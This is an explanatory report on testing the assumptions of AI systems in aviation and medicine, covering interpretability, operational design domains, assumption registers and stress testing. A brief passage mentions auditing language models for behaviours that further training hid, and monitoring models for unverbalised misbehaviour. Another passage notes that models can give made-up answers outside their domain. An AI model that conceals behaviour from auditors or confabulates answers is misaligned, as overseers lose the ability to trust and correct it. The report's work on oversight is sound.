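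The quality of the explanations can also vary between hospitals. *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback* tested an AI system that rates surgeons' skill at handling a needle, and scored how reliable its explanations were for surgeons operating on prostates of different sizes. At the hospital that supplied the training data, the scores for two groups of surgeons were about 0.54 and 0.47. At a second hospital both were about 0.63, and at a third the order reversed, with 0.58 and 0.63. A hospital therefore needs to test the explanations on its own cases if it wants to use them to check a model.

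Developers and researchers who have time to examine a model have had more success. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from a large set of hospital records. A closer look showed that a visit from a priest strongly predicted death. The pattern was real, but the predictions could go wrong if visiting habits changed. The pattern was easy to spot because the visit was labelled in the records, whereas someone has to work out what an unlabelled patch of grey pixels means.

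### Inside a runway-landing network

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to understand a network from its internal parts. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a network that finds the four corners of a runway in an image taken during an approach. A computer can then calculate the camera's position from the corners and the runway's known dimensions. The researchers wanted evidence that the network relied on the runway itself rather than on incidental features such as haze or colour.

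Their network is a vision transformer. It splits each 224 × 224 pixel image into a 16 × 16 grid of patches, combines information from all 256, and then represents each patch p as a list of 384 numbers, z_p.

For each corner k, the last stage of the network multiplies z_p by a set of weights, w_k, to get a score for every patch. It converts the scores into shares, α_pk, that add up to 1, and uses them to average the positions of the patch centres, c_p:

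estimated position of corner k = Σ α_pk c_p.

This stage has only about 1,500 parameters. The researchers kept it small so that nearly all the work of finding a runway would have to happen earlier, where they could study it in the patch representations.

A single one of the 384 numbers doesn't usually correspond to something a person would recognise. Valentin and colleagues therefore looked for a dictionary of 512 directions, d₁ to d₅₁₂, that could rebuild each representation from a few parts:

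z_p ≈ x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + … + x₅₁₂d₅₁₂, with at most 8 of the x values different from zero.

An algorithm alternates between choosing the best few directions for each patch and adjusting the directions to fit the patches better. The resulting dictionary of directions accounted for more than 90% of the variation in a batch of representations not used in the fitting. Each direction is a feature that can be active or inactive in a patch. The researchers looked at the patches where selected features were most active and found that some of these features responded to runway edges, threshold markings or the horizon.

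They sorted the features by how evenly each one appeared across four image sources, rather than relying on these pictures. The sources were the X-Plane flight simulator, Google Earth Studio, ArcGIS and Bing Maps. All four show runways from the approach, but they differ in colour and texture. A feature equally common in all four probably responds to something they share, so the researchers called it "content". They called a feature "style" if it was concentrated in one or two sources.

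To measure this, they divided the standard deviation of a feature's four activity rates by their average. If a feature is active in 2% of patches from every source, the result is 0. If it is active in 8% of patches from one source and none from the others, the average is still 2%, but the standard deviation is about 3.5% and the result is about 1.7. They classified the half of the features with the lowest results as content and the other half as style.

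Finally, they estimated how much the network's output depended on each feature. Each feature's score was

‖Wdⱼ‖ × average |xⱼ|,

where W contains the weights for all four corners. The first part measures how strongly those weights respond to the feature, and the second measures how active it is on average. Content features accounted for 81.7% of the total score, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points over five training runs.

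### What the 82% can and cannot show

The 82% did not distinguish a more accurate network from a less accurate one. Valentin and colleagues trained one version starting from a network pretrained on a large general image collection, and another starting from random parameters.

| Version | Median error in training | Median error on test images | Share of weight on content features |
|---|---|---|---|
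| Pretrained | 1.3 pixels | 1.9 pixels | 82% |
| Trained from scratch | 1.5 pixels | 3.2 pixels | 80% |

The difference in test error matters because errors above two pixels can misplace the aircraft by hundreds of metres. Both versions did well in training, and an engineer would have wanted to use the content share to predict that one of them would do much worse on new images. The content share was almost the same for both, and the researchers accept that it can't explain the gap.

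The figure also depends on where the researchers divided the features. They cut at the median, so half the features counted as content regardless of how many really had to do with runways. A stricter cut would lower the share without any change to the network. The two groups may still be meaningful, since the content half had much more than half of the weight, but 82% is not the proportion of the network's decisions that rest on sound evidence.

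A feature's score also doesn't measure how the answer would change without that feature. The shares that determine a corner's position depend only on differences between patches, so a feature that was equally strong in every patch could have a high score and no effect on the answer. Researchers could test each feature's effect by switching features off one at a time, which Valentin and colleagues leave for future work.

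The split could also hide an assumption that holds in all four sources. If every image showed a clear sky, a feature that worked only in clear weather would be equally common in all four and would count as content. Because the images came from simulators and satellite data, features that depend on something real cameras lack, such as a perfectly clean lens, could also pass. A person has to consider what the sources have in common, just as a radiologist has to notice that two collections of X-rays use different markers.

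Other assumptions are explicit. The network needs a separate component to find the runway and crop the image around it. At airports with parallel runways, a coloured square in the corner of the image indicates which runway the network should use. The analysis of features excluded that corner, so the 82% does not measure whether the network follows the square correctly.

A randomised network would be a useful control here, as it was for saliency maps. Even an untrained network can produce features that look meaningful, so a comparison could show how much of the result comes from training. The researchers also say they need to check whether the features remain stable when they retrain the network with new seeds.

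### A detector for missing runways

Valentin and colleagues used the same features to build a detector that decides whether to trust the network's answer. For each image, it records whether each feature is active (aⱼ = 1) or not (aⱼ = 0), and calculates

probability that the image is suitable = σ(b + Σ βⱼaⱼ), with b ≤ 0 and every βⱼ ≥ 0.

The function σ converts the total into a probability. The constant b can only lower the total and each active feature can only raise it, so the detector rejects an image unless it finds enough familiar features. In the highlighted version, the detector used about 34 of the 512 features, and 78% of those were content features.

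The detector's AUC was 0.96, but the unsuitable images were crops from the same collection with all four corners of the runway outside the frame. The result shows that the detector can usually identify whether the runway is in the picture, which would be useful if the component that crops the image failed.

The more dangerous case may be an image in which the runway is visible but the network puts a corner in the wrong place. The experiment did not test whether the detector would catch this, or how it would respond to fog or unfamiliar markings. The detector has one practical advantage over those that only flag an image as unusual, because an engineer can see which expected features were missing.

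### How readable are neurons?

Researchers turned to dictionaries because individual neurons seemed hard to understand. A neuron is a unit that combines its inputs into a single number. Anthropic (2023) gave the example of a neuron in an image classifier that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The common explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons.

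In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this explanation was mostly wrong. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. In early audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these halves had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on what counts as one job and on how weak a response must be for researchers to ignore it.

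The evidence from image models is more relevant to networks that process images of runways or X-rays. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image classifier, were easy to interpret. Cammarata reports that 99–100% were easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data. If that holds for other image networks, developers could make a network easier to inspect by choosing a different design.

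Two further studies support the claim that neurons are more readable than researchers had thought. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to help describe neurons in one language model. Another model used the descriptions to distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

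Even if a network's neurons are readable, there can be too many for a person to check. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open language models need for each token (a word or part of a word) to keep their prediction error from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9% of neurons in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Nobody could check that many descriptions by hand for every word, though another AI system might be able to. The group has not yet tested Cammarata's 90% figure.

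The descriptions may also hold only for some inputs. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that they are valuable only if they predict a model's behaviour in new situations, and suggests testing them on gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns the model has never seen. A description based on ordinary text could be accurate for such text but wrong for the unfamiliar inputs that matter most for safety.

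The runway dictionary would probably still be needed even if individual neurons were readable. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects no superposition in these neurons but thinks it does occur in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its results. The patch representations that Valentin and colleagues studied are closer to this running total than to individual neurons.

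Some evidence suggests that inspecting neurons can expose a dependency nobody has pointed out. In Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), neurons helped an auditor find behaviours that further training had hidden in language models. The method compares each neuron with its counterpart in the original model, and a hospital that buys a finished system might not have the original. Neurons were also usually less accurate at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

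Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain whole networks. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team now concentrates on monitoring models for misbehaviour they do not put into words, and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Unlike an investigator who starts from an incident, an engineer who has to approve a landing system before its first flight does not already know which behaviour to explain.

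## How are a model's assumptions written down before deployment?

Even if engineers can't read a network's assumptions from its parameters, they can write down the conditions in which the system is supposed to work and look for evidence on each one. Aircraft engineers already do this for conventional systems. Developers of a learned component also use this list to decide what training data to collect, so a condition missing from the list may also be missing from the data and the tests.

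### What developers have to state

In March 2024 the European aviation regulator, EASA, published Issue 02 of its *Concept Paper* on machine learning, which lists what a developer should document. The table applies the main items to a hypothetical network that locates a runway in camera images.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Intended function | Estimate the aircraft's position for a pilot who can also see the runway |
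| Operating conditions | Daylight, visibility above 5 km, less than 6 km from the runway |
| Combinations | Low sun only when the runway is dry |
| Sensor | Limits on the camera's brightness, contrast and blur from vibration |
| Data sources | Which airports, which cameras and which images developers kept for testing |
| Meaning of the label | A "corner" is the corner of the paved surface, not of the painted markings |
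| Expected human response | The pilot takes over within five seconds of an alert |
| Outside the range | The display removes the position and sounds the alert |

The failures in the earlier cases belong in different rows. Hospitals that bought Epic's first sepsis model did not know what its training label meant. In Thailand, Google's developers had decided what the system should do with a blurred image, but had not worked out how rejecting an image would affect the patient. Boeing had recorded an assumption about how pilots would respond, but it was wrong.

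EASA also asks developers to describe what happens when the system does not perform as expected, and to involve future users from planning to approval. A nurse from one of the Thai clinics, for example, could have told the developers about the poor light.

### The written domain and the actual range

The operational design domain (ODD) is the written statement of the conditions in which a system is meant to operate. The term comes from automated driving, where a developer might restrict a car to motorways in clear weather. The validity range is the set of conditions in which the model performs as required. Editing the ODD does not change the validity range, which changes only if the model or the requirement does.

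Suppose a clockmaker uses the textbook pendulum formula and can tolerate an error of 1%. The formula is that accurate for release angles up to about 23 degrees. An ODD of "up to 15 degrees" is inside this validity range and leaves a margin. An ODD of "up to 45 degrees" would include swings for which the formula is wrong by almost 4%. If the clockmaker later needs an accuracy of 0.1%, the validity range shrinks to 7 degrees, and the 15-degree ODD becomes too wide.

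Nobody can calculate the validity range of a large neural network in this way, so its ODD is a claim that needs testing. The dangerous conditions are those inside the ODD but outside the validity range, because users expect reliable answers there. Leaving conditions the model could handle out of the ODD only makes the model less useful. Retraining can change the validity range while the ODD stays the same. For example, D'Amour and colleagues trained retinal models that differed only in their random starting values, yet the models performed differently on images from a new type of camera.

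EASA uses two terms where the car industry uses one. The "operational domain" is the set of conditions for the whole system, and the "ODD" is the more detailed set for the learned component. The component's ranges are often narrower than the system's. Occasionally they are wider, because developers may train a model on conditions outside the planned range to improve its performance inside it.

### A collision-avoidance system written as a table

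Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, show what such a document looks like. The researchers, from the German Aerospace Center, described the domain of PYCASX, an experimental program that tells pilots how to avoid another aircraft. Conventional versions look up the advice in a precalculated table that is too large to store easily on today's certified aircraft computers. PYCASX uses neural networks to compress it, with one network for climbing or descending and another for turning. These are some of the conditions for the whole system:

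| Subject | Include or exclude | Condition | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airspace | Include | Altitude | 10,000 to 66,000 feet |
| Airspace | Exclude | Structures | Any |
| Weather | Exclude | Adverse conditions | Any |
| Communication | Include | Range of position broadcasts | At least 20 nautical miles |
| Other aircraft | Include | Type | Aeroplane |
| Other aircraft | Include | Airspeed | 0 to 600 knots |
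| Other aircraft | Include | Maximum density | 0.06 per square nautical mile |
| Own aircraft | Include | Climb or descent rate it can reach | At least 2,000 feet per minute |

Each network then has its own table, with extra columns for the source of each value and how the values are distributed in the data. For the network that advises climbing or descending, the researchers replaced altitude with the difference in altitude between the two aircraft, up to 10,000 feet either way. That is the largest gap the aircraft can close in 60 seconds, the furthest ahead the network looks, because each can climb or descend at up to 5,000 feet per minute.

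The broadcast range is linked to speed in the same way. Two aircraft flying towards each other at 600 knots each close 20 nautical miles in a minute. If the broadcasts reached only 15 nautical miles, the pilots would have at most 45 seconds' warning instead of 60. Anyone who changes one row therefore has to check the others.

Two of the assumptions look optimistic. Following earlier research, Werner and colleagues assume that the pilot reacts in zero seconds. A pilot who took five seconds to start climbing at 2,000 feet per minute would end up about 170 feet lower than one who reacted at once. The researchers also assume that GPS positions contain no error, reasoning that large errors at high altitude have only uncommon causes, such as solar storms. Deliberate jamming can also cause large errors, and the table has no row for it. But anyone who reads the table can see both assumptions and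 object to them.

Missing rows are harder to object to. Under the rules for this kind of table, a condition that isn't listed is assumed to have no effect, and Werner and colleagues say that developers must check that assumption. They compare their work with an earlier ODD for a similar system. That ODD listed only six conditions and did not specify the type of aircraft, so developers could have included helicopters in the training data without breaking any rule. A monitor built from it would not have checked the type of aircraft either.

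The format also can't express a range that depends on another condition. Suppose a landing system can handle crosswinds of up to 30 knots on a dry runway but only 15 on a wet one. The table would list crosswinds from 0 to 30 knots and both kinds of runway, so a 30-knot crosswind on a wet runway would count as inside the domain. EASA asks developers to record such dependencies, and Werner and colleagues accept that their format needs extending.

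### Looking for assumptions nobody has stated

Engineers can look for missing conditions through hazard analysis, starting from a possible harm and asking how the system could contribute to it. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, warns against relying on failure modes and effects analysis, which lists how each part can break and what would follow. That method suits hardware that fails at random and at measurable rates. Software fails because of its design, and an accident can happen while every part works as intended.

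Khlaaf therefore recommends methods that cover the whole system, including System-Theoretic Process Analysis. Engineers using this method list the actions a system can take and ask what would happen if the system took each one when it shouldn't, failed to take it, took it at the wrong time, stopped it too soon, or continued it too long. On Air France 447, the stall warning stopped too soon, and asking how that could happen might have led engineers to the 60-knot rule. Asking how a sepsis alert could come too late leads engineers to ask when blood results arrive.

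Asking the right question doesn't guarantee a good answer, as Boeing's assumption about pilots' reactions to MCAS shows.

Developers can also describe the system's surroundings methodically. Werner and colleagues divided the airspace into six layers, adapting a model from the car industry, and listed what each contained. They then drew a diagram of everything involved in an encounter between two aircraft, with the properties of each element. This led them to add the pilot's reaction time, which was not in their table for the whole system. They also searched an existing dataset for further conditions, but found none. For systems with sensors, they suggest tracing the signal's path to see what could affect it. For a camera used to find a runway, this would mean following the light from the Sun to the tarmac, then through haze and the windscreen to the lens.

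EASA expects experts to review the ranges and how they depend on each other, but the experts can't examine every combination. The table for the climb-or-descend network has eight numerical ranges and two sets of flight rules. Dividing each range into low, middle and high would give 2 × 3⁸ = 13,122 combinations.

Experts may also share a mistaken belief, as Airbus's engineers did about how the A330's filter would handle a faulty sensor unit. A reviewer who does a different job may notice more, as when dermatologists suspected that surgical ink was misleading a skin cancer network.

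Some assumptions arise only during development. A developer who discards blurred images from the training data creates a new requirement that the camera take sharp ones. EASA asks developers to report such requirements to the people who assess the safety of the whole system. In Thailand, a report like this could have prompted someone to ask how often the clinics' images would be blurred.

### Deriving the domain from data

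*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-step method that starts from recorded situations instead of a list written by experts.

1. Developers represent each recorded situation as a point, with coordinates such as speed and relative altitude. They set some points aside and remove duplicates from the rest.
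2. They give each remaining point xᵢ a bell-shaped function, which scores how close a new situation x is to it.
3. They combine these scores into a single score between 0 and 1.
4. If they have examples of situations outside the domain, they narrow the nearby functions until those examples score below a chosen limit.
5. They use the points set aside to choose a threshold. For example, they can set it so that no more than 10% of new situations from the same source would fall below it. Any situation that reaches the threshold counts as inside the domain.

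With a single condition, the score for one recorded point is

αᵢ(x) = exp(−(x − xᵢ)² / 2σᵢ²),

where σᵢ sets the width of the bell. The score is 1 at the point itself, 0.61 at a distance of σᵢ and 0.01 at three times that distance. The method gives wider bells to points with close neighbours, so an isolated record has little influence beyond its immediate surroundings. The combined score is

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x))(1 − α₂(x)) … (1 − α_N(x)).

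Suppose two recorded situations give a new one scores of 0.6 and 0.5, and all the others are too far away to matter. The combined score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. If the threshold is 0.9, the new situation is outside the domain. A third nearby record with a score of 0.6 would raise the combined score to 0.92 and bring the new situation inside the domain.

The researchers tested the method on collision-avoidance data, with 622,110 recorded situations for vertical advice and 385,925 for horizontal advice. They knew the true domain, so they could check the results on a million test situations. More than 99% of the situations that the method placed inside the domain belonged there. If the method had accepted every situation, 79% would have belonged there for vertical advice and 74% for horizontal advice.

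However, the method also rejected many situations that belonged in the domain. With the threshold set to exclude 10% of familiar situations, it accepted only 59% of the test situations inside the vertical domain and 46% of those inside the horizontal one. The 10% applies to new situations from the same source as the records, but many test situations came from parts of the domain that the records did not cover. A system limited to the situations the method accepts would often not operate where its designers had intended it to.

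Unlike a table of separate ranges, the method can exclude a combination of conditions. A simpler approach, the convex hull, draws the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains every record. The researchers removed one region from the vertical data and checked whether each method counted it as part of the domain. The convex hull wrongly included 55% of the situations they tested there, compared with 4% for the new method. The new method included only about 0.5% when it also had examples showing that the region was outside the domain.

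Christensen and colleagues stress that the result shows where data are plentiful, not where the system is safe. The 1990s pneumonia records included many patients with asthma, so a domain derived from those records would probably include them, but it would not show that their low death rate depended on intensive care. The method also can't add a variable that nobody recorded. The researchers haven't tested it on mislabelled records or on conditions that change between development and use, and they present it as a supplement to expert knowledge.

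### A register for a sepsis alert

An ODD lists conditions, but a hospital also needs to know why it should believe each one holds and what to do if it doesn't. It can record this in a register of assumptions. The example below is for an invented hospital that plans to use a sepsis alert on its general wards. The limits are illustrations, not medical recommendations.

| Assumption | Reason for believing it | Limit | Test | Monitor | Action if it fails |
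|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The "sepsis" label in the training data matches doctors' judgement | Two doctors agreed with most labels in a small sample | At least 90% agreement | Doctors review 200 records, including untreated patients | Review 50 records each quarter | Suspend the alert, correct the labels and retrain |
| The alert comes before staff recognise sepsis | The supplier removed treatment orders from the inputs | At least half of correct alerts come before the first order | Replay old records and time each alert | Monthly time from alert to first order | Stop relying on it as an early warning and ask the supplier for a new version |
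| A recent blood count is available | Staff order one when a patient arrives | Less than 24 hours old | Remove the count from old records and score them again | Daily share of patients without one | Show "no score" and use the usual checklist |
| Patients resemble those in the local trial | The wards' admission rules have not changed | Adults, with a sepsis rate of 2–6% | Measure accuracy separately on each ward | Monthly sepsis rate and patient mix by ward | Switch off the alert on that ward and test again |
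| Blood results arrive in the expected units | The supplier's specification lists them | Daily median within 20% of its usual value | Send known results through a test system | Daily median for each blood test | Block scores until technicians fix the connection |
| A nurse sees the patient within 30 minutes | Nurses did so in a trial on two wards | 90% of alerts | Run a trial on a busy night shift | Response times in the alert log | Send alerts to a dedicated team |

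The second column shows where the evidence is weak. The hospital's only evidence that blood results will arrive in the right units is the supplier's document, which lists them, so the hospital should test this before anyone uses the alert.

A limit also determines how much testing the hospital needs. If doctors agreed with 180 of 200 labels, or 90%, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be as low as 85%. For the hospital to show with the usual 95% confidence that the true rate was above 90%, doctors would have to agree with about 189 of the 200. The hospital should set its limits before it sees the results, or staff may be tempted to choose limits that the alert has already met.

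The assumptions in these rows can affect one another. Suppose that the wards admit 300 patients a week and 4% develop sepsis. If the alert detects 60% of these cases and wrongly flags 17% of the other patients, roughly the rates Wong and colleagues found at Michigan, nurses receive about 7 correct alerts and 49 false ones a week, or 8 a day. If sicker patients arrived and the share wrongly flagged doubled, nurses would receive about 15 alerts a day and might miss the 30-minute limit even though staffing hadn't changed. An analyst who looked only at response times would wrongly blame the nurses.

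### What regulators ask for

EASA's Concept Paper is guidance, not law. Issue 02 covers only models that stop learning before approval, in systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 for comment until 12 August. It adds advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent. It also adds reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit logic. An EASA (2026) paper for a September conference still describes Issue 03 as proposed.

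EASA is also preparing formal rules, and in November 2025 it published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, containing what it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the agency as saying that organisations would have to define an operational domain for each AI system and show that their data represent it. EASA would not allow models to learn during operation, and at first it would limit how critical their tasks could be.

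According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), EASA planned a second notice for 2026 that would connect the general specifications to existing aviation rules. However, EASA's September paper lists only the first notice.

EASA sets objectives without prescribing how to meet them. Werner and colleagues broke five of these objectives into 11 requirements and judged that their framework fully met eight. It only partly met the requirement to list the conditions for each network, because they could not specify how the values were distributed before collecting the data. They also found it unclear whether EASA would accept an ODD derived from data, which matters for the method of Christensen and colleagues.

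Halldale reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents airline pilots, considers a black box unsuitable for safety-critical uses if nobody can understand or trace how it reaches its decisions. A written description of the domain where a model is meant to operate would not meet that standard.

*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, draft guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published in January 2025, recommends that manufacturers of medical devices describe the intended users and their training, the device's place in clinical work, its inputs, the sources of its data and how they determined the correct answers. It also recommends that they report known limitations and results for different groups of patients. Separate FDA guidance from December 2024 lets a manufacturer describe planned changes to a model and how it will test them.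 If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Manufacturers don't have to follow FDA guidance, but they have good reason to do so when they apply for approval.

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, requires developers to document systems it classes as high-risk, including many AI-based medical devices. They must record the system's purpose, their main design choices and assumptions, and the source and labelling of the data. They must also state what they assume the data measure. The instructions for users must describe the system's limitations and the circumstances that could reduce its accuracy.

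As passed, the Act set these duties to begin in August 2026 for systems used in listed areas such as employment, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest. The Act applies to aircraft through aviation law, and EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response to the Act.

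### Models without a defined domain

Khlaaf argues that general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, have no defined operational design domain (ODD). People can use them for so many tasks that nobody can assess the risks of the model as a whole. Aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, and no standard approval covers vehicles in general. Khlaaf proposes treating AI the same way, with a separate ODD and risk assessment for each intended use.

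Khlaaf's ODD has five groups of conditions: the field of use, the people involved, the parts of the system through which harm could arise, characteristics such as age or disability that might put someone at a disadvantage, and the assets that need protection. Assessors work through these to find possible harms, then rate each by severity and likelihood. Khlaaf accepts that estimating likelihood is an unsolved problem, because developers design a model's learning process but don't specify what it learns.

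A hospital that wants a language model only to summarise patients' notes could specify the types of note, the languages and who checks each summary. But it would know much less than the developer about the model's training data. The AI Act partly addresses this by requiring developers of general-purpose models to tell companies that build on them about the models' capabilities and limitations.

Khlaaf's groups are also categories, whereas many conditions in the collision-avoidance table are measurable ranges. The category "human health", for example, has no upper limit that a summary could exceed. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues used 18 scales to rate how demanding a question is, and these might supply such limits. A hospital could allow only questions below a certain level of specialist knowledge, but it would first have to show that the scales predict dangerous mistakes on its own questions.

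Precisely defining a model's operational design domain (ODD) does not stop it from answering questions outside that domain. The European Cockpit Association warns that an AI system at the edge of its ODD may produce a made-up answer with no warning to the user. Developers therefore need a separate check that recognises such questions before anyone acts on the answers.

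## How are written assumptions tested before deployment?

Once developers have written down an assumption, they can look for evidence that it is false. The simplest tests can only find failures. Others estimate how often a model fails, put an upper limit on that rate, or prove that a particular failure is impossible.

| Method | What a good result establishes | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
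| Stress test | The model behaved as expected in the chosen cases | Conditions nobody thought to test |
| Several training runs | The behaviour depends little on chance | Shortcuts that every copy learns |
| Automated search | The search found no failure among the listed conditions | Conditions missing from the list |
| Validation at a new site | How accurate the model is there | How other sites differ |
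| Silent trial | How accurate the model is on live data | How people respond to its output |
| Statistical certificate | An upper limit on failures under stated disturbances | Any other disturbance |
| Formal verification | A property holds for every input in a range | Properties nobody wrote down |

### Three kinds of stress test

A stress test checks one stated expectation about a model, and D'Amour and colleagues distinguish three kinds.

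A stratified test divides the ordinary test data into groups, for example by skin type, and measures performance in each, because an average can hide a serious weakness. A skin classifier that is right for 95% of patients overall could be right for only 60% of a group that makes up 5% of them, if it is right for about 97% of the rest.

A shifted test measures average performance on data that differ from the training data in a chosen way. Developers can alter existing data, for example by adding noise to images. They can also collect new data with different equipment, as in the test of retinal models on an unfamiliar camera. Some reporting standards for medical AI require a shifted test.

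A contrastive test changes one thing about an input and checks whether the output changes when it shouldn't. The German dermatologists did this when they compared a network's answers for the same moles with and without surgical ink. This test can find changes in output that average accuracy misses. If a change in image contrast makes 60 right answers wrong and 60 wrong answers right among 1,000 patients, accuracy stays the same, although 12% of patients would get a different answer.

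One type of test can reveal a dangerous assumption that another misses. A stratified test of the 1990s pneumonia networks would probably have found them accurate for asthmatics, whereas a contrastive test that changed only the asthma entry would have revealed how asthma affected their predictions.

Stratified tests work only for features someone recorded, and small groups give imprecise results. In a group of 100 patients, a measured accuracy of 60% is uncertain by about 10 points either way. Artificial changes can also differ from real ones. For example, adding noise to old X-rays does not reproduce everything a new scanner might do to an image.

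### Why one training run is not enough

A stress test result applies only to the trained copy of the model that was tested. D'Amour and colleagues found that copies can behave differently even if only the random seed used in training has changed. Each retraining produces a new copy, so developers need to know whether that copy would pass too.

Testing a handful of copies gives only a rough estimate of how many would fail. If one copy in five would fail a stress test, there is an 11% chance that ten copies all pass (0.8¹⁰). After ten passes, developers can say with 95% confidence only that no more than 26% of copies would fail. Lowering that figure to 5% would take 59 copies that all pass, which few developers of large models could afford. They therefore have to test the exact copy they plan to release.

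If developers choose the best of ten copies of a model by its stress-test score, they should test it again on fresh data, because part of its lead is probably due to chance.

### Searching for failures automatically

Conditions can combine in thousands of ways, too many for developers to test by hand. Martin, Patrikar and Scherer (2025), in *AutoODD*, let a language model choose which to try. An expert first lists categories, such as weather and time of day, with several options for each. The search then repeats four steps:

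1. The language model picks one option from each category, guided by any pattern in the failures so far.
2. In a fixed share of rounds, such as 10%, the program overrides this choice. It picks the combination with the highest predicted chance of failure, weighted by how common that combination is in use.
3. Another tool turns the description into an input, such as an image, and runs the black box on it.
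4. The program records whether the black box passed and updates its predictions.

To make these predictions, the program converts each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions have similar lists. It then fits a Gaussian process for each category. This statistical method uses the results for similar options to estimate an untried option's chance of failure and how uncertain that estimate is.

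The researchers first tested AutoODD's search on networks that had to name both a handwritten digit and its colour. There were ten digits and ten colours, and the researchers left ten of the 100 combinations out of the training data: every 7, every cyan digit, or ten pairs chosen at random. A random search that never repeats a test needs about 92 tests on average to find all ten. AutoODD did much better when the missing combinations shared a digit or colour than when they were chosen at random.

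The second test used AirTrack, a system that detects other aircraft in camera images, with no planted failures. Five categories gave 1,440 combinations. An image generator drew the scenes, and the researchers added the movements of real aircraft. The search found failures faster than a version that made its overrides at random, and many more failures than a version without overrides. It did worse when the language model could consult the predictions itself, partly because the model could repeat tests.

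Martin and colleagues accept that an expert still has to define the categories. If nobody lists a dirty lens, the search will never include one. The 1,440 combinations also include some unlikely ones, such as snow in summer, and one image is weak evidence about a whole combination. Engineers would need to confirm each failure with real footage, because an unrealistic image could have caused it.

### New sites and silent trials

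Testing a model at a new hospital exposes it to differences that the testers did not have to think of in advance. The testers freeze the model and its alarm threshold, then collect results for patients at a hospital that supplied no training data. People who have not seen the model's output decide the correct diagnoses. If the hospital first adjusts the model on its own records, as the four health systems did with Epic's second sepsis model, it has to test the adjusted model on other patients.

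Testing a model on five thousand X-rays from one hospital gives a precise estimate of its accuracy there, but does not show how accuracy varies between hospitals. A model that did well at five randomly chosen hospitals could still do badly at up to 45% of hospitals, at the usual 95% confidence level. A hospital therefore has good reason to run its own test, even when the supplier's tests at several other hospitals were successful. Neither the supplier's tests nor the hospital's own will expose a shortcut that works at every site, such as recognising a patient's sex.

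In a silent trial, the model runs on live data at the hospital that plans to use it, but staff do not see its output. The trial can reveal problems that do not appear in old records, such as blood results that arrive too late or in the wrong units. A silent trial at the Thai eye clinics could have shown, before the system sent any patient elsewhere, that it would reject more than a fifth of the images.

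A silent trial also makes the model's accuracy easier to measure, because once doctors act on alerts, early treatment may prevent an illness and make a correct warning look like a false alarm.

Technical faults may appear within days, but measuring accuracy takes longer. The invented hospital with the sepsis alert has about 12 sepsis cases a week. If the alert detects about 60% of them, the hospital needs about 370 cases, or seven months of data, to measure the detection rate to within 5 percentage points. After two weeks, the estimate would be uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

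Because nobody sees the output, the trial can't show what people would do with it. It would not have exposed the asthma rule either, because asthmatics would have continued to receive intensive care.

### A certificate for a black box

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a certificate that puts an upper limit on how often a model fails. It requires the model's outputs but not its parameters. A regulator first sets the acceptable failure probability, δ, and the disturbances that the model must tolerate, ε₁ to ε_k. The developer then has to show that

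P(total) ≈ ω₁P(failure | ε₁) + … + ω_kP(failure | ε_k) ≤ δ,

where each ω is the share of operating time in which a disturbance occurs. Levy and Perl apply this to a camera that tells a car when to brake, with a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour. The figures below are invented to show how the sum works for their three disturbances.

| Disturbance | Share of operating time | Failure probability | Contribution |
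|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | 1 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Glare | 0.05 | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Scratched lens | 0.001 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The total is 9 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the model passes. If scratched lenses were twice as common, the total would be 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ and the model would fail. The shares of operating time are therefore assumptions too, and testing the model cannot check them.

To estimate each failure probability, the developer follows these steps:

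1. Take an image that the model classifies correctly and make many randomly disturbed copies of it.
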